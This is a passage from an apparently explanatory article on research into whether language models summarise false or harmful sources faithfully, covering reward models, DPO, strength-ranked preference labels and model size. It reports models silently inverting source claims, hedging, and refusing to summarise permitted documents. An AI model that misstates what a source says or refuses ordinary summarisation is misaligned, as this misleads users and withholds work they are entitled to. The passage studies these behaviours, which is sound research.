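| Safety, all categories | 78.6% |
| Health and safety misinformation | 50.0% |
| Hard mathematics | 95.7% |
| Simple false facts | 23.1% |

The reward model preferred the faithful response in about 85% of all comparisons, so the labels do not seem to penalise faithfulness in general. But the preference was weaker for safety topics than for contested questions, and it was reversed for simple false claims unrelated to safety, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth.

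In a comparison of real model outputs, by contrast, the reward model scored faithful and unfaithful outputs about equally on safety documents. When the researchers scored Olmo 3 7B's outputs at eight points during DPO, the unfaithful ones scored higher each time. The researchers rely on the templates because real unfaithful outputs were often fluent corrections that might earn a high score for their writing. That concern is reasonable, but real preference pairs also differ in writing quality, so the templates may overstate how well the labels protect faithfulness.

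The second test removed safety data from the Tülu 3 recipe. A language model identified answers containing refusals, warnings and similar behaviour, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without them. They filled the gaps with repeated examples to keep the amount of data the same. The table shows the results after DPO.

| Training data | Safety score | Overall gap | Gap on safety documents | Gap on facts and mathematics |
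|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80.1 | 21.8 | 40.4 | 20.8 |
| Without safety data | 48.4 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 25.0 |

Removing the safety data cut the gap on safety topics by 7.5 points, but four fifths of it remained, and the gap on facts and mathematics grew. These results support a smaller role for safety training than the researchers give it when they call it a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics.

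The Tülu 3 labels are another possible explanation. GPT-4o rated answers for truthfulness, so a summary that repeated a false claim could lose to one that corrected it. The filter would not have removed this incentive, because its instructions treated simple factual corrections as unrelated to safety. This explanation also fits the reward model's preference for unfaithful responses to simple false facts. It fits less well with the preference for faithful responses in mathematics, unless the model often missed the mistakes. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation directly.

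For the third test, the researchers started from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B and ran DPO on 1,119 new pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document and the rejected answer was an unfaithful one. The resulting model's gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO checkpoint under the same prompt.

The new pairs therefore did much less damage than the original ones. But before any DPO, the gap under this prompt was only 6.3 points:

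| Tülu 3 8B | Faithful on confirming documents | Faithful on opposing documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 94.7% | 88.4% | 6.3 |
| After DPO on the original pairs | 95.7% | 74.1% | 21.6 |
| After DPO on the new pairs | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 |

The retrained model was slightly more faithful than its starting point on confirming documents and slightly less faithful on opposing ones, although its labels rewarded faithfulness on opposing documents. The new dataset was also less than 1% of the size of the original. Part of the improvement over the released checkpoint may come from not training on the original pairs.

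Zahraei and colleagues did not test whether the change made the retrained model less safe or less capable in general. They also caution that their results can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the data it used, so another preference method trained on the same pairs might widen the gap just as much. In their own full run of the recipe, SFT alone had already produced a gap of 9.7 points, so they describe DPO as the stage that adds most to the gap, not as its only cause.

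### What this means for strength ranking

Strength ranking would label the larger model's summary as chosen. On opposing documents, Llama 3.1 8B was faithful 89.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 69.6%. If the two models' errors are independent, the probability that the rule chooses an unfaithful summary over a faithful one is

$$0.899 \times (1 - 0.696) \approx 0.27$$

The rule would choose a faithful summary over an unfaithful one with probability $(1 - 0.899) \times 0.696 \approx 0.07$. In the remaining 66% of pairs, both summaries are faithful or both are unfaithful. So when exactly one summary is faithful, the rule would choose the unfaithful one about four times in five.

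The two models' errors are probably not independent, since the same claims are likely to be hard for both. But the two rates alone limit how far off the estimate can be. The rule would choose the less faithful summary in at least 20.3% of pairs (if the 70B model failed on every document where the 8B model did) and at most 30.4% (if they never failed on the same document).

Curci and colleagues' formula, applied to the same figures, implies that a classifier that always predicted the unfaithful summary was chosen would match the label in about 60% of pairs. DPO could therefore lower its loss by making the model less faithful.

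The size of the problem depends on the prompt and the documents. The following estimates also assume independence:

| Documents and prompt | 8B faithful | 70B faithful | Rule chooses the less faithful summary | Rule chooses the more faithful summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing, plain prompt | 89.9% | 69.6% | 27% | 7% |
| Opposing, model reasons first | 79.7% | 54.3% | 36% | 11% |
| Opposing, told to report only what the document states | 87.8% | 86.8% | 12% | 11% |
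| Confirming, plain prompt | 97.1% | 95.7% | 4% | 3% |
| Real posts with health misinformation, plain prompt | 56.4% | 60.7% | 22% | 26% |

Ordinary training data probably contains few documents as extreme as FaithConflict's opposing ones. If one document in 20 were opposing and the rest confirming, the rule would choose the less faithful summary in about 5% of pairs and the more faithful one in about 3%. The average would look harmless, but the labels for the opposing documents would still mostly favour unfaithful summaries.

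An explicit instruction to report only what the document states almost removed the difference between the two Llama models. A developer could add this instruction when generating answers for preference pairs. But Gemma 3 12B became 6.6 points less faithful with it, largely because the instruction also banned the separate notes that had let the model report a claim while openly disagreeing with it.

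### Faithfulness by model size

Zahraei and colleagues describe a "reverse scaling law", in which larger and more capable models are less faithful on opposing documents. The final versions of all five open model families with two sizes fit this pattern, but the difference varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B was 20.3 points less faithful than the 8B model, while Gemma 3 27B was only 1.7 points less faithful than the 12B model.

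Before DPO, the larger model was not always less faithful. After SFT, Tülu 3 70B was more faithful than Tülu 3 8B, at 92.9% against 89.6%, and it fell below the 8B model only after DPO. The larger Olmo 3 model was already less faithful than the smaller one after SFT. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference in Tülu 3. Strength ranking might work better with answers from models without preference training.

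The gap also depends on the task. When asked to extract the document's conclusion almost word for word, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 2.5 points, and the 8B model had a gap of 11.8 points. The larger model followed the document better when the task left little room for rewording.

The strongest commercial models failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap under the plain prompt, at 32.3 points, but it refused to summarise 46.6% of opposing safety documents and silently inverted only 1.3%. A reader can see a refusal and consult the source. Preference labels that rewarded refusals would train different behaviour from labels that rewarded silent corrections, although FaithConflict's main measure counts both as unfaithful.

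The results for real documents were quite different. The researchers gave seven models 328 Reddit posts that contained health misinformation and averaged 38 words. Llama 3.1 8B summarized 43.6% of the posts unfaithfully and the 70B model 39.3%, a difference of only 14 posts. Silent inversion almost disappeared, perhaps because the claims in the posts were less forceful than those in the invented studies.

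Hedging was the most common error on these posts, including phrases that only attribute a claim to its author. If hedging is excluded, the unfaithful share falls to 18.6% for the 8B model and 5.2% for the 70B model, so the larger model looks clearly better. More than half of the 8B model's remaining errors were refusals.

Reasoning first made all seven models more faithful on the posts, although it had made Llama 3.1 70B much less faithful on FaithConflict. The researchers warn that FaithConflict's highly credible documents can't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. They also tested only single documents with a single instruction, so the results may not carry over to conversations or answers that combine several sources.

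### Ordinary sources and unfamiliar falsehoods

Larger models are often more faithful to sources that they have no reason to dispute. In *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) had five models convert 1,500 academic, legal, policy, financial and medical documents into conversations between a host and an expert. GPT-4o scored how well the source supported each turn, from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated at 0.63 with those of human annotators.

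Qwen2.5-14B averaged 3.55 and Qwen2.5-32B averaged 3.75. Qwen2.5-72B scored about the same as Qwen2.5-32B, so the benefit of size seems to have levelled off. GPT-4o scored highest, at 3.89, but its size isn't public and it was also the judge of its own podcasts. When Dutta and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge instead, GPT-4o's podcasts were still rated more faithful than Qwen2.5-72B's.

Model size had a clearer effect on how much of the source a podcast covered. On a similar scale, the three Qwen models averaged 3.5, 3.97 and 4.37, from smallest to largest. A strength ranking that put the 72-billion-parameter model above the 32-billion-parameter one would therefore reward fuller coverage but would hardly distinguish more faithful podcasts from less faithful ones.

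The podcasts also show a kind of error that FaithConflict doesn't measure. Google's NotebookLM made a podcast from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The podcast mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. That is true, but it can't have come from the paper, which appeared five years before ChatGPT. The sentence about Saturn's size has the same problem.

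*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* tested false sources, but found almost none of FaithConflict's effect. Nine open models turned short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. The researchers made false versions by swapping people, places, dates and other details for others of the same kind. They also wrote fictional versions with invented names. The table gives average faithfulness from 1 to 5, as scored by the model Kimi K3:

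| Size of model | True facts | False facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion parameters | 4.94 | 4.92 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.73 | 0.05 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.73 | 0.07 |

Larger models were more faithful with both true and false facts, and the difference in faithfulness between true and false facts was smallest for the largest models. Part of this advantage came from language skills, because the models also had to write in Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers. The small models averaged 1.43 in Upper Sorbian and the largest averaged 4.85, compared with 4.70 and 4.97 in English.

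The two studies' results may differ because the models knew less about the Czech and Slovak facts. Many of those facts were obscure, and even the best model correctly identified an input as true, false or fictional only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. FaithConflict uses claims that a large model is much more likely to recognise as false, and many of them are also harmful. Some of the Czech examples showed the same behaviour with familiar facts, though. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

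The choice of judge also affected the result. Across all models, false inputs lowered the score by 0.049 with Kimi K3 as the judge, but by 0.177 with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. On 108 outputs not used to tune the judge's prompt, agreement with human scores was 0.71 for Kimi K3 and 0.35 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect agreement. A poor judge can thus make models look much less faithful to false sources than they are. FaithConflict's judge matched the human majority on all 100 summaries checked, but Zahraei and colleagues describe that sample as small and note that it came from one model.

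Judging by these results, strength ranking might favour faithful summaries for some sources but not others. Olmo 3 paired Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B, and FaithConflict tested neither. In the study of Czech and Slovak facts, the somewhat larger Qwen3 1.7B had the lowest faithfulness score of all nine models, at 3.49. On ordinary sources, the 0.6B model might well make enough mistakes that strength ranking would usually choose the more faithful answer. On a source with a well-known falsehood or a harmful claim, the larger model might be more likely to change what the source says.

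Neither these studies nor Geng and colleagues nor the developers of Olmo 3 trained a model on strength-ranked labels and tested its grounded generation. A direct test would train one model twice on the same pairs of source-based answers, once with strength-ranked labels and once with labels from people who had checked the sources. Before running it, a developer could have the stronger and weaker answering models summarise the same few hundred documents and count how often the stronger one was less faithful. The sample would need to include documents with false or offensive claims, because an average over ordinary documents could hide the errors.
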